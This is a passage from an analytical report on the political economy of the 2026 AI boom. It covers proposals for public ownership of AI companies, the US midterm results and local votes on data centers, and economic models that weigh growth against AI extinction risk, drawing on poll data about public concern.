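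Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with a bill imposing a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies. The companies would pay in shares, which would go into a sovereign wealth fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund would pay dividends to Americans and finance housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). *Tell Congress* (2026), a MoveOn petition for the bill, puts the fund's value at nearly $7 trillion. In October, Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) still described public ownership as an idea in circulation rather than a settled policy.

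If the Sanders fund paid out 4 percent of its value each year, every US resident would receive about $800. That is somewhat more than Furman estimates the boom now adds to GDP per resident. But the political effect could be quite different, because a check is much easier to notice than a share of economic growth. A president could also arrange for the checks to arrive in an election year.

Still, a visible payment does not guarantee votes. In 2020 the Treasury printed President Trump's name on pandemic relief checks, and he lost the election that November, although the pandemic makes that a poor test. Alaska has paid residents an annual dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in that time it has elected Republican, Democratic and independent governors. Politicians may gain little from paying a dividend that people already expect every year, though they could lose a lot by cutting it.

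### Growth far outside past experience

If the 15 percent jump in GDP per person that economists have bet on came in 2028, with inflation and the rest of the term as in the earlier worked example, Fair's equation would predict about 62 percent of the two-party vote for the party in office, a landslide on the scale of Lyndon Johnson's in 1964. A win that large would not necessarily keep the party in power for many years, since Johnson's party lost the White House four years later.

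The 62 percent figure is doubtful. Fair's equation assumes that each extra point of growth adds as much to the incumbent party's vote as the last, but few elections have tested this at such high growth rates. Committed partisans would limit the swing. People would probably get used to rapid growth, so a slowdown from 15 percent to 5 might feel like a failure. Widespread job losses could also cancel much of the incumbent party's gain.

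Postwar Japan is probably the best precedent for very fast growth in a large democracy. From the late 1950s to the early 1970s, its economy grew by around 9 percent a year, and the Liberal Democratic Party governed throughout. Yet the party's share of the vote fell from about 58 percent in 1958 to 47 percent in 1972. It stayed in power until 1993, helped by a divided opposition and an electoral map that favored the countryside. Japan shows that a party can dominate a democracy for decades during and after a boom, but the party's falling vote share suggests that growth alone did not keep it in power.

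However fast the economy grows, opposition parties should still be able to promise to continue a popular boom, and voters should still be able to blame the government when it ends. The finding that windfalls leave democracies unchanged is less certain to hold. Caselli and Tesei tested the effects of ordinary movements in commodity prices, and their model predicts no change in a democracy only if the windfall is too small to push it over the threshold. A large enough windfall could make staying in office worth far more to a government than it is now, and could also fund its efforts to stay.

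For an AI boom to keep one party in power for many years, the government would have to control the money. It might, if AI replaced so many workers that most tax revenue came from a few companies instead of from wages. Citizens would then have less leverage over the state, much as they do in countries that depend on oil revenue. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) argues that this process can reverse when oil production falls, but AI revenue would not run out the way an oil field does. This path to lasting one-party rule is speculative, but it is more plausible than one that relies on voters' gratitude, because the party would not have to remain popular.

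### Would the party's AI policy last too?

A party that stayed in power for many years might still change its AI policy, as the Trump administration did when it turned away from minimal rules. Pressure to change can come from a party's own supporters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, pointed to hostility toward AI in the president's base while Trump was moving toward Sanders on public ownership.

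Tying AI policy closely to one party may make it less durable. Anton Leicht, in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, warned that the AI industry's alliance with Republicans exposed it to a backlash in which Democrats would return to power and impose "vengefully strict regulation." Republicans have since lost both houses of Congress, though they still hold the presidency. Leicht advised people who work on AI policy to avoid sounding like members of either party, since no majority is permanent.

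A policy can also outlast its party's time in power if the other party comes to depend on it. Public ownership of AI companies could create this dependence. If a safety rule reduced AI share prices by 10 percent, a fund holding $7 trillion of the shares would lose $700 billion on paper, and households might receive smaller dividends. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that ownership would give the government a reason to make sure the companies never fail. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation. Voters could still replace the president, but the next one, from either party, would have the same reason to keep AI share prices high.

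## What happened in the elections held during the AI boom?

The first large electoral test of the AI boom came in November 2026, when the Republicans lost both houses of the US Congress while the economy was growing and AI companies were investing heavily. The boom did not protect the party in office from the political effects of high prices and an unpopular war. It is much less clear whether the boom gained or lost the Republicans a few votes. Voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they had the chance, but very few named AI as the main reason for their choice of candidate.

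### The size of the defeat

The Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races still undecided on December 4, according to Lee's *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026). No party had won more since 1990, when the Democrats took 267. Earlier reports, such as ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (November 22, 2026), gave lower totals because some close races took weeks to settle. The ABC News article also reported that Senate Democrats would hold 56 of the 100 seats, including two independents who sit with them.

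The president's party usually loses House seats at a midterm, but rarely as many as the Republicans did, who lost at least 45. The Democrats received about 56 percent of the national House vote and the Republicans 42 percent. Two years earlier the Republicans had been almost 3 points ahead, so the gap moved by nearly 17 points, close to the largest midterm swing since 2000. Tien and Lewis-Beck had expected the Republicans to lose between 17 and 33 seats. Another model projected a 46-seat Democratic gain, which looked like an outlier before the election but was almost exactly right, though a single accurate forecast may be luck.

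The Republicans lost by too much for the result to show whether the boom helped them slightly. They won about 43 percent of the votes cast for the two main parties. Furman's simulation and Fair's presidential equation together imply that AI added about 0.2 percentage points to the vote share of the party in office. By Fair's equation, the Republicans would have needed almost 11 more percentage points of growth to reach half the vote, and House elections respond less to the economy than presidential elections do.

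### How voters saw the economy

Some of the usual indicators looked healthy. *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (Boak, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 share index had risen more than 10 percent since the start of the year and that unemployment was 4.2 percent. But annual consumer price inflation was 3.7 percent, up from 3 percent when President Trump's second term began, despite his promise to bring prices down.

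In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 people, about two-thirds of voters said Trump's policies had made the economy worse. About 8 in 10 of those who said so backed the Democratic candidate for the House, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). About two-thirds of voters also said his policies had fueled inflation. In 2022, when prices were rising much faster, only about half said the same of President Biden's policies.

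Party loyalty explains only some of these answers. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), which gives results from the same survey, puts Democrats and Democratic leaners at 48 percent of voters. If two-thirds of all voters thought Trump had harmed the economy, at least a quarter of those critics must have been independents or Republicans. More than nine in ten Republicans still voted for their party's House candidates. Independents, about a third of the electorate, favored the Democrats by 56 percent to 39.

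Voters did not give the government credit for growth in 2026, and many may not have noticed it. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. Most were worried about the price of gas and groceries. About 9 in 10 voters in the same survey said living costs had played a crucial or major part in their choice of candidate for Congress.

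Even in Texas, where developers are building many data centers, most voters who said inflation had caused them hardship supported James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race. About 2 in 10 Texas voters reported severe hardship, and three-quarters of them supported him. Another 6 in 10 reported moderate hardship, and he won most of them as well. Nationally, CBS News (2026) found the same pattern among people who said their finances had worsened over the past two years.

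The boom did not obviously win over the people who had gained most from it either. Households with incomes of $300,000 or more, which are likely to own a lot of stock, voted for Democratic House candidates by 60 percent to 39, a slightly wider margin than among people earning less than $30,000. These figures, from the morning after the election, understate the Democrats' final margin, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with any large electoral reward for rising share prices.

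The rich voted against the Republicans despite their stock gains, but this does not refute Koch and Lin's finding that a strong stock market helps the incumbent in places with many shareholders. High earners were more worried about democracy than other voters were, and people with advanced degrees, who often earn a lot, voted Democratic by about two to one. Without their stock gains, the rich might have voted against the Republicans by an even larger margin.

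There was little sign in 2026 that voters rewarded growth that went to the rich, although earlier research had also suggested that they do, because such growth produces good economic news. Boak reported that about 7 in 10 voters said the economy favored the wealthy. In California, even most voters with household incomes of at least $300,000 agreed.

### How much AI mattered to voters

Most of the exit poll evidence comes from one survey, which the polling firm SSRS conducted for the Associated Press, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox News, NBC and Versant. Similar results reported by these organizations therefore don't independently confirm one another.

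The figure that best supports the idea of an AI election is that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, quoted it but pointed out that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cited NBC's exit polls for the same majority. Other polls seem to say almost the opposite:

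| What pollsters asked | Share choosing AI or data centers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Was it a crucial or major factor in your vote? | 56 percent | Hiscott and Hendrycks |
| Was it a crucial factor? | About 25 percent | Boak |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? (NBC News, before the election) | 3 percent | Reason |
| What drove your vote? (Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, after the election) | 1 percent | Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* |

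These results are compatible because the questions differ. A voter who rates issues one by one can call most of them major, but a voter who has to choose one will probably choose prices. The first kind of question measures how many people care about AI, and the second comes closer to measuring its salience. Neither shows how many votes AI changed. People also explain their own choices poorly, as Healy and Lenz found.

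A rough calculation suggests that single-issue voters did not decide the election. If 3 percent of voters cared most about data centers and all of them switched from the Republicans to the Democrats for that reason, the Democrats' margin would have grown by 6 points, because each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other. The Democrats won by about 14 points, so they would still have won by about 8 without those switches. This calculation overstates the effect of data centers, because many of those voters would have supported the Democrats anyway.

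AI could more easily have changed the outcome of close races. In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted, a Republican with a record of supporting AI, lost by about 5 points, so the result could have been different if about 2.5 percent of voters had switched parties. AI may also have influenced voters who never mentioned it. Reason argues that voters dislike data centers mainly because they expect higher electricity prices, and that this added to their anger about the cost of living. That is plausible, but the Iran war had also raised energy costs, and poll answers about prices don't show how much data centers or the war were to blame.

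### The local votes on data centers

Local ballots provide the clearest evidence of hostility to the buildout. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 contests on November 3, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article in the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or supported them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would have covered data centers and some other developments.

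Other counts differ, mostly because of timing and definitions. The day after the election, Reason reported that opponents had won all but two of the 41 contests. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that more than 30 restrictions had passed, compared with Ballotpedia's 27. The higher figure probably includes pro-development measures that failed. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), described all 41 measures as restrictions, although about a third asked voters to approve or support development. The same page cites a Bloomberg headline that only one town had voted in favor of data centers, which matches Ballotpedia's result.

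Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), avoids some of this confusion by recording whether each outcome restricts or allows data centers, regardless of what a "yes" vote means. A ban that passes and a rezoning that fails therefore both count as defeats for the industry.

The 40 defeats are weaker evidence of national opinion than they sound. Twenty-one were in Ohio, including four on rezoning in one city, Wilmington. Nine were only advisory. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where residents are already angry about a project. However, national surveys also show opposition. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters opposed building data centers in their community, and Gallup had found in May that seven in ten Americans did too.

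If Democrats and Republicans object to data centers equally, those objections alone cannot explain why voters changed parties. In a Newsweek discussion that Mills describes, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said he saw little difference between the parties' voters in the areas that passed restrictions. Voters would also have had to blame the Republicans for the buildout, and some probably did. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes a Hart Research poll, publicized by the campaign group Climate Power, that gave the Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in competitive areas. That advantage doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

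### Campaign money and defeated candidates

The AI industry's best-known electoral defeat was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews unseated Senator Darline Graham. Andrews ran ads calling Graham "Data Center Darline" and accusing her of caring more about a data center than about the cost of living. Graham had received $4.5 million in AI money, one of the largest totals in the country, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

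Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, supported Graham. It announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, and it and its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties. Hashim described South Carolina as the only competitive race it took part in. A group that mostly supports candidates who are almost certain to win will have a high success rate whether or not its money helped them win. South Carolina is therefore more informative, though one race in such a bad year for Republicans is weak evidence.

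Supporters of regulation did better. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that backs candidates who favor rules for AI and data centers, spent money in six races and its candidates won all of them. That may not be surprising in a Democratic landslide. If each candidate had a 90 percent chance of winning without the group's help, all six would win more than half the time.

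Newsweek also argued that the members of Congress most favorable to AI were the most likely to lose. It had rated every member from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeat it had recorded by the day after the election were boosters. This count means little unless we also know how many of the Republicans who won were boosters. If most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would have been too, even if nobody had based their vote on AI. The count also came too early to include many of the eventual losers.

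However, Reason noted that Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Its explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Alternatively, candidates in difficult districts may have been more willing to try the message. Under either explanation, the pattern doesn't support the idea that opposing data centers was an easy way to gain votes.

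Democrats who took a hard line against data centers won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three states with many data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The construction jobs should have been easiest to see in these states, so the results count against the idea that the buildout makes local voters grateful to the party in charge. But Greg Abbott, the defeated Republican governor of Texas, had also grown more skeptical of data centers before the election, and Texans had many other reasons to change parties.

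### An AI backlash, or a backlash against the president?

Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory. Chow wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that anger over data centers helped fuel it. Mansoor went further in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (2026), treating hatred of data centers as the main lesson of the election. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026; originally published by The Conversation) also argued that the issue helped the party.

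Hashim concluded instead that AI had decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hiscott and Hendrycks likewise said its effect on the congressional elections was unclear. Their caution is somewhat more credible because their employer campaigns for AI safety and would benefit if politicians believed that voters had punished the industry.

Hashim's view fits the evidence better. The Republicans lost ground across most of the country, including many places where nobody had proposed a data center. Voters had other reasons to be angry, and the party would have lost seats even in a calmer year, as the president's party usually does in midterms. ABC News attributed the scale of the Democratic victory to high prices, the Iran war and concern about corruption.

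These causes also affected one another. The war raised energy prices, which raised inflation, which hurt the president's popularity. AI probably had opposing effects, since it added to growth and share prices but also to interest rates and electricity costs. A single national result is not enough to separate these influences. A better test would compare the swing toward the Democrats in similar counties that differed in whether a data center had opened nearby and in how local electricity bills had changed.

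The Republicans' poor result suggests that light regulation and heavy AI investment are not enough to keep a party popular. Boak called the AI buildout the major driver of growth and wrote that Trump had encouraged it by refusing to write stronger federal oversight into law. Furman's simulation suggests that this overstates AI's contribution to growth, but Trump had tied himself closely to the boom. A much larger boom, or the same boom with low inflation, could produce a different result.

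The vote also does not necessarily show support for safety regulation. A town that bans data centers is deciding how to use its land, water and electricity. The ban does not make a developer test its models for dangerous capabilities, and the developer can build elsewhere. In focus groups run by Cygnal, participants complained that data centers were "soulless" buildings where hardly anyone worked, and some suspected that technology companies would use them to collect more personal data. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard a more general complaint that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of people's control.

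Voters seem to want the government to be tougher on the industry. About 6 in 10 said in the AP Voter Poll that AI would hurt society more than help it. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. But a crackdown could mean cheaper electricity, protection from layoffs or a moratorium on data center construction, and few of those voters were probably thinking of an approval requirement for frontier models.

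Voters who wanted strict rules for frontier AI would also often have had trouble telling which candidate was more likely to support those rules. Newsweek rated the average Republican and Democrat in Congress similarly on AI safety and regulation. A member's party predicted their position in only one of the five categories, data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on the five-point scale and Democrats averaged 1.97.

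The result could still lead to such rules, and Hashim thinks it has made strong federal legislation much more likely. It could also slow the boom. He quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans on new data centers could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in US capacity.

### Taiwan and South Korea

AI accounts for a larger share of growth in Taiwan and South Korea than in the United States, because their factories export the chips and servers that American companies import. If voters reward governments for an AI boom, the effect should be easier to see there.

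Taiwan's economy was about 8 percent larger in the second quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, mainly because of demand for AI hardware. That July, 24 districts voted on whether to remove their legislators from the opposition Kuomintang, in a campaign that the governing Democratic Progressive Party supported. Despite this growth, all 24 legislators kept their seats, and seven more survived similar votes in August.

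A recall is an unusual kind of election, however. Voters were judging individual legislators, mostly in districts where the Kuomintang was already strong, and the campaign was largely about relations with China and how the opposition had used its majority in the legislature. Responsibility for the economy was also divided, because the opposition controlled the legislature but not the presidency.

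Local elections, such as South Korea's in June 2026 and Taiwan's in November 2026, are also poor tests of how a chip boom affects voting. Taiwan's voters often vote differently in local and national elections. The Kuomintang won most of the mayoral and county races in 2018 and 2022, but the Democratic Progressive Party won the next presidential election both times.

South Korea voted in June 2026, a year after President Lee Jae-myung replaced a predecessor who was removed after declaring martial law. The closest precedent is the 2018 vote, when Lee's party also held the presidency about a year after an impeachment. It won 14 of the 17 top regional posts that year with no AI boom, so a governing party in that position can do very well without one.

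## Does prosperity make people more willing to accept risk?

A boom can lead some people to take more financial risks, but there is little sign that the AI boom has made Americans more willing to accept danger from AI. In both 2023 and 2026, 52 percent felt more concerned than excited about AI. Research on other risks is mixed. In experiments, people who hear about a technology's benefits tend to think it is safer. But people also spend more on staying alive as they get richer, and in economic models this can make a rich society very cautious about AI.

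### Benefits that make a danger look smaller

People might accept more danger from AI because it benefits them more, or because prosperity has made them less worried about danger in general. They might also come to believe that AI is less dangerous, as psychologists have found people do when they see more benefit in a technology.

More dangerous activities may also be more beneficial on average, since society tends to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless. Yet people usually assume that the more beneficial an activity is, the less dangerous it is. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) linked this assumption to how people felt about the activity, since those who liked it rated its benefits high and its risks low, and those who disliked it did the reverse. Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic, where "affect" means a feeling that something is good or bad.

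*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested the idea. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities, from pesticides to air travel. About half had only five seconds for each rating, which left little time for anything but a gut reaction. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others, where −1 would mean the two were perfect opposites.

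In the second experiment, more than 200 American students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of each, and then rated them again. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale. Their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage contained no information about benefits. Passages about high benefits likewise lowered the students' average risk ratings. But the passages changed the rating they addressed as intended in only half of the trials, and the other rating moved as predicted in fewer than half of those.

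*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The main result held, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. If the same is true of AI, good economic news could reassure people about its safety, but bad economic news might not make them worried again. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither study proves that feelings are the cause, because people could connect risk and benefit by reasoning.

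The affect heuristic is unlikely to weaken demand for AI regulation much as long as most households can connect AI with its costs more easily than with its benefits. Public opinion in 2026 also does not fit the heuristic very well. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described high hopes and growing worry in the same population. But the hopeful and the worried could be mostly different people, in which case the heuristic could still apply to each person.

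### Bolder investors

Investors seem to take more risk in good times, but it is hard to tell from market data whether they have become more willing to accept risk or just expect higher returns. Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, separated these explanations with an experiment on 162 finance professionals at a trade fair. Each saw a chart of either a booming or a crashing stock market and was asked how they would invest in it. They then received 200 Swiss francs and decided how much to bet on the draw of a ball, with an even chance of losing their stake or getting back two and a half times as much.

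The draw had nothing to do with the stock market, and everyone knew the odds. Even so, participants who had been thinking about a boom bet 57.7 percent of their money on average, compared with 45.2 percent for those who had been thinking about a crash. The crash group also reported more fear. In a follow-up experiment, people took less financial risk while expecting painful electric shocks, which supports the idea that fear made the crash group bet less. Cohn and colleagues think real booms and crashes could have stronger effects than a chart.

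The result may not apply to the public. In *Countercyclical risk aversion*, Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann ran the test on students and found that booms and crashes had no effect on how much the students invested and caused no consistent emotional reaction. There is some evidence of the effect among ordinary savers. Customers of an Italian bank became more cautious about a hypothetical gamble after the 2008 financial crisis, but many had also lost money by then or had reason to expect worse returns.

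The experiments also concern small bets that people make for themselves. Someone who bets more in an experiment may still not want a company to take risks with everyone's safety. If the finding applies to AI at all, it probably applies best to people who resemble the participants, such as investors, and perhaps to the executives who decide when to release a model. A boom could then lead AI companies to take more risk while the public stayed just as cautious.

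### Why richer people might want more safety

Research on climate change suggests that prosperity can make people more concerned about distant dangers. Kahn and Kotchen (2011), in *Business Cycle Effects on Concern about Climate Change*, found that when unemployment rose in a US state, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment." They also became less likely to say that global warming was happening and less supportive of policies to limit it. Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining Public Concern about Climate Change*, examined more than 30 years of polls and concluded that the Great Recession most likely caused the sharp fall in American concern after 2008. Opinion in Europe followed a similar pattern.

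If hard times push distant dangers out of people's minds, an AI boom should increase concern about AI, but perhaps only if it creates jobs. Both studies point to jobs as the reason for the effect, and the AI boom has come with weak hiring. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017) also cast doubt on the economic explanation. They interviewed the same 1,000 or so Americans repeatedly through the recession, which makes their evidence stronger on this point. People whose own finances or local economies got worse were hardly more likely than others to lose interest in climate change. Changing signals from political leaders seemed to explain the decline better.

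Economists have a more direct measure of how much people care about safety, called the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. Economists usually estimate it from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. Viscusi and Masterman (2017) found in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* that when income rises by 10 percent, this value rises by about 5 to 7 percent in the United States and by about 10 percent in other countries.

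Richer people therefore pay more for safety, but not necessarily a larger share of their income. If an American's income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, the payment might rise from $1,000 to about $1,500, falling from 2% of income to about 1.5%. The share matters because a boom also raises incomes by a percentage. Whether richer people should turn down growth to stay safe depends on whether the value of their lives rises faster than their incomes, and these estimates suggest it doesn't.

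### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g each year, but with a probability δ each year of killing everyone. Society makes one decision, the number of years T for which to run it. The results are:

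consumption: c = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

Here c₀ is consumption today. A utility function, u, converts consumption into well-being, and being dead counts as zero. Society should choose the T that gives the highest expected well-being:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The size of the population and the weight given to the future multiply the whole expression, so they do not change the best T.

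Another year of running the AI brings growth of g but carries a probability δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in multiples of a year's consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the well-being a person gets from one extra dollar. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile if δ × v(c) is less than g. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. A year of 10 percent growth would then justify an extinction risk of up to 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent.

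How long society should go on depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

In the model, the constant ū makes life better than death. The important number is γ, which determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as consumption grows. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2, and an eighth when γ is 3. As extra dollars lose value, life becomes more valuable by comparison, so v rises until the risk is no longer worth taking.

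If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, society should stop when v reaches 10. With today's consumption set to 1 and γ equal to 1, v equals 6 + log c, so log c must reach 4. Consumption is then 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years to reach, and the chance of surviving that long is only two-thirds. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

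| γ | Years of running the AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2 percent |

Jones invented the 1 percent risk as an illustration. If the risk were 2 percent a year, it would exceed the 1.7 percent limit from the beginning, so society should never turn the AI on in any of these three cases.

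In a second version of the model, society takes a single gamble when it adopts the AI and, if it survives, gets 10 percent growth forever. The highest acceptable risk is about 35 percent when γ is close to 1, but 4.9 percent when γ is 2 and 1.9 percent when it is 3. Even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1 percent risk when γ is 2, because well-being can never rise above ū. If the AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk when γ is 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. People who want AI to move fast therefore have a stronger case if they can credibly promise cures for diseases than if they promise only growth.

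### Applying the model to the boom

Furman estimated that the AI boom has raised US GDP by about 0.6 percent. If consumption rose permanently by the same amount, the gain would justify a one-time extinction risk of about 0.6 ÷ 6, or 0.1 percent, in Jones's model. This figure hardly depends on γ because the gain is so small. By the same arithmetic, a safety rule that permanently cost a tenth of the boom's gains would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one chance in 10,000.

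For a much larger boom, γ matters a great deal, and estimates of the value of life give some idea of its size. With v at 6, Jones's formulas imply that when consumption rises by 1 percent, the dollar value of a year of life rises by about 1.2 percent if γ is 1 and by 2.2 percent if γ is 2. Viscusi and Masterman's figures are lower than both and, taken literally, imply that people should become more willing to gamble as they grow richer. Costa and Kahn (2004) found that among American workers between 1940 and 1980, the value of life rose by 1.5 to 1.7 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. That matches a γ of about 1.4, which in the example above would mean running the AI for almost 10 years and accepting a 9 percent risk.

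Comparisons over time are more relevant to a boom than comparisons between richer and poorer workers, so Costa and Kahn's figures are probably the better guide. Jones, like many economists, prefers values of γ above 1, but evidence on how people trade money for safety gives only limited support to the most cautious versions of the model.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people feel that extinction would be much worse, which would make them more cautious than the model predicts. The model also implies that people with low incomes should be more willing to gamble than the rich, because an extra dollar means more to them. But this holds only if they receive some of the gains, and most of the AI boom's stock market gains have gone to households that were already well off.

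### Spending on safety

In the first paper, society can only run the AI or stop it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), society can pay to make it safer. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay about $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying. Spread over 20 years, that amount could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk. In most versions of the model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was worthwhile, even with no weight on future generations. One percent of GDP is about two-fifths of what companies now spend on data centers.

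Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent. So a rich country will sometimes give up a lot of income for safety. But Americans could see people dying of Covid-19, while the worst dangers of AI are still only predicted.

Faster growth could reduce the total danger. Aschenbrenner and Trammell give two reasons in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If each stage of technology has its own dangers, moving through the stages faster means less time exposed to each. A richer society also loses less well-being when it gives up consumption for safety, and has a better future to protect, so it should choose to spend more on safety. Danger would then rise at first and fall later, as pollution has in some countries that grew richer. In an earlier version, which Jones summarizes, Aschenbrenner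 suggested that humanity may now be in a "time of perils," advanced enough to face great danger but not yet rich enough to spend enough on reducing it.

The argument assumes that governments respond to the danger as they should. It is also weaker if speed itself creates danger, for example by leaving safety researchers less time to study each model before the next one arrives. Because many people have this worry about frontier AI, the argument gives a government little reason to relax its rules during a boom, and would instead support combining growth with strict rules.

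All these models describe what people with certain preferences should choose, not how they vote. Voters may not think about AI at all when they choose a candidate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that a few people with an unusually high tolerance for risk may decide whether to deploy powerful AI. It also warns that the standard utility function uses one number to describe both how people spread their spending over time and how much danger humanity should accept, though the two may have little to do with each other.

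### What Americans think of AI

Americans' concern about AI rose as the boom began and has barely changed since, which suggests that the boom has not softened attitudes. The share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI was 37 percent in 2021, 52 percent in 2023, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in the latest survey. In that latest survey, 9 percent were more excited than concerned and 37 percent took the middle option. Surveys that do not offer a middle option tend to report more positive views. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

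On other questions, Americans have become more worried over time. Quinnipiac University reported in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

Several polls have asked about the pace of AI. Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*), while Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov (2026) asked adults about its advance. The AP-NORC poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) asked about the development of AI in the United States.

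| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 2026 | about 60 percent | about 30 percent | 6 percent |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63 percent | 19 percent | 2 percent |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 71 percent | not given | 2 percent |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | September 2026 | 64 percent | 27 percent | 8 percent |

The questions differ too much to show a trend within the year. Pew, for example, recorded 16 percent who were not sure, and some of them might have said "about right" if pushed to choose. But in every version, a clear majority thought AI was moving too fast, and very few wanted it to speed up.

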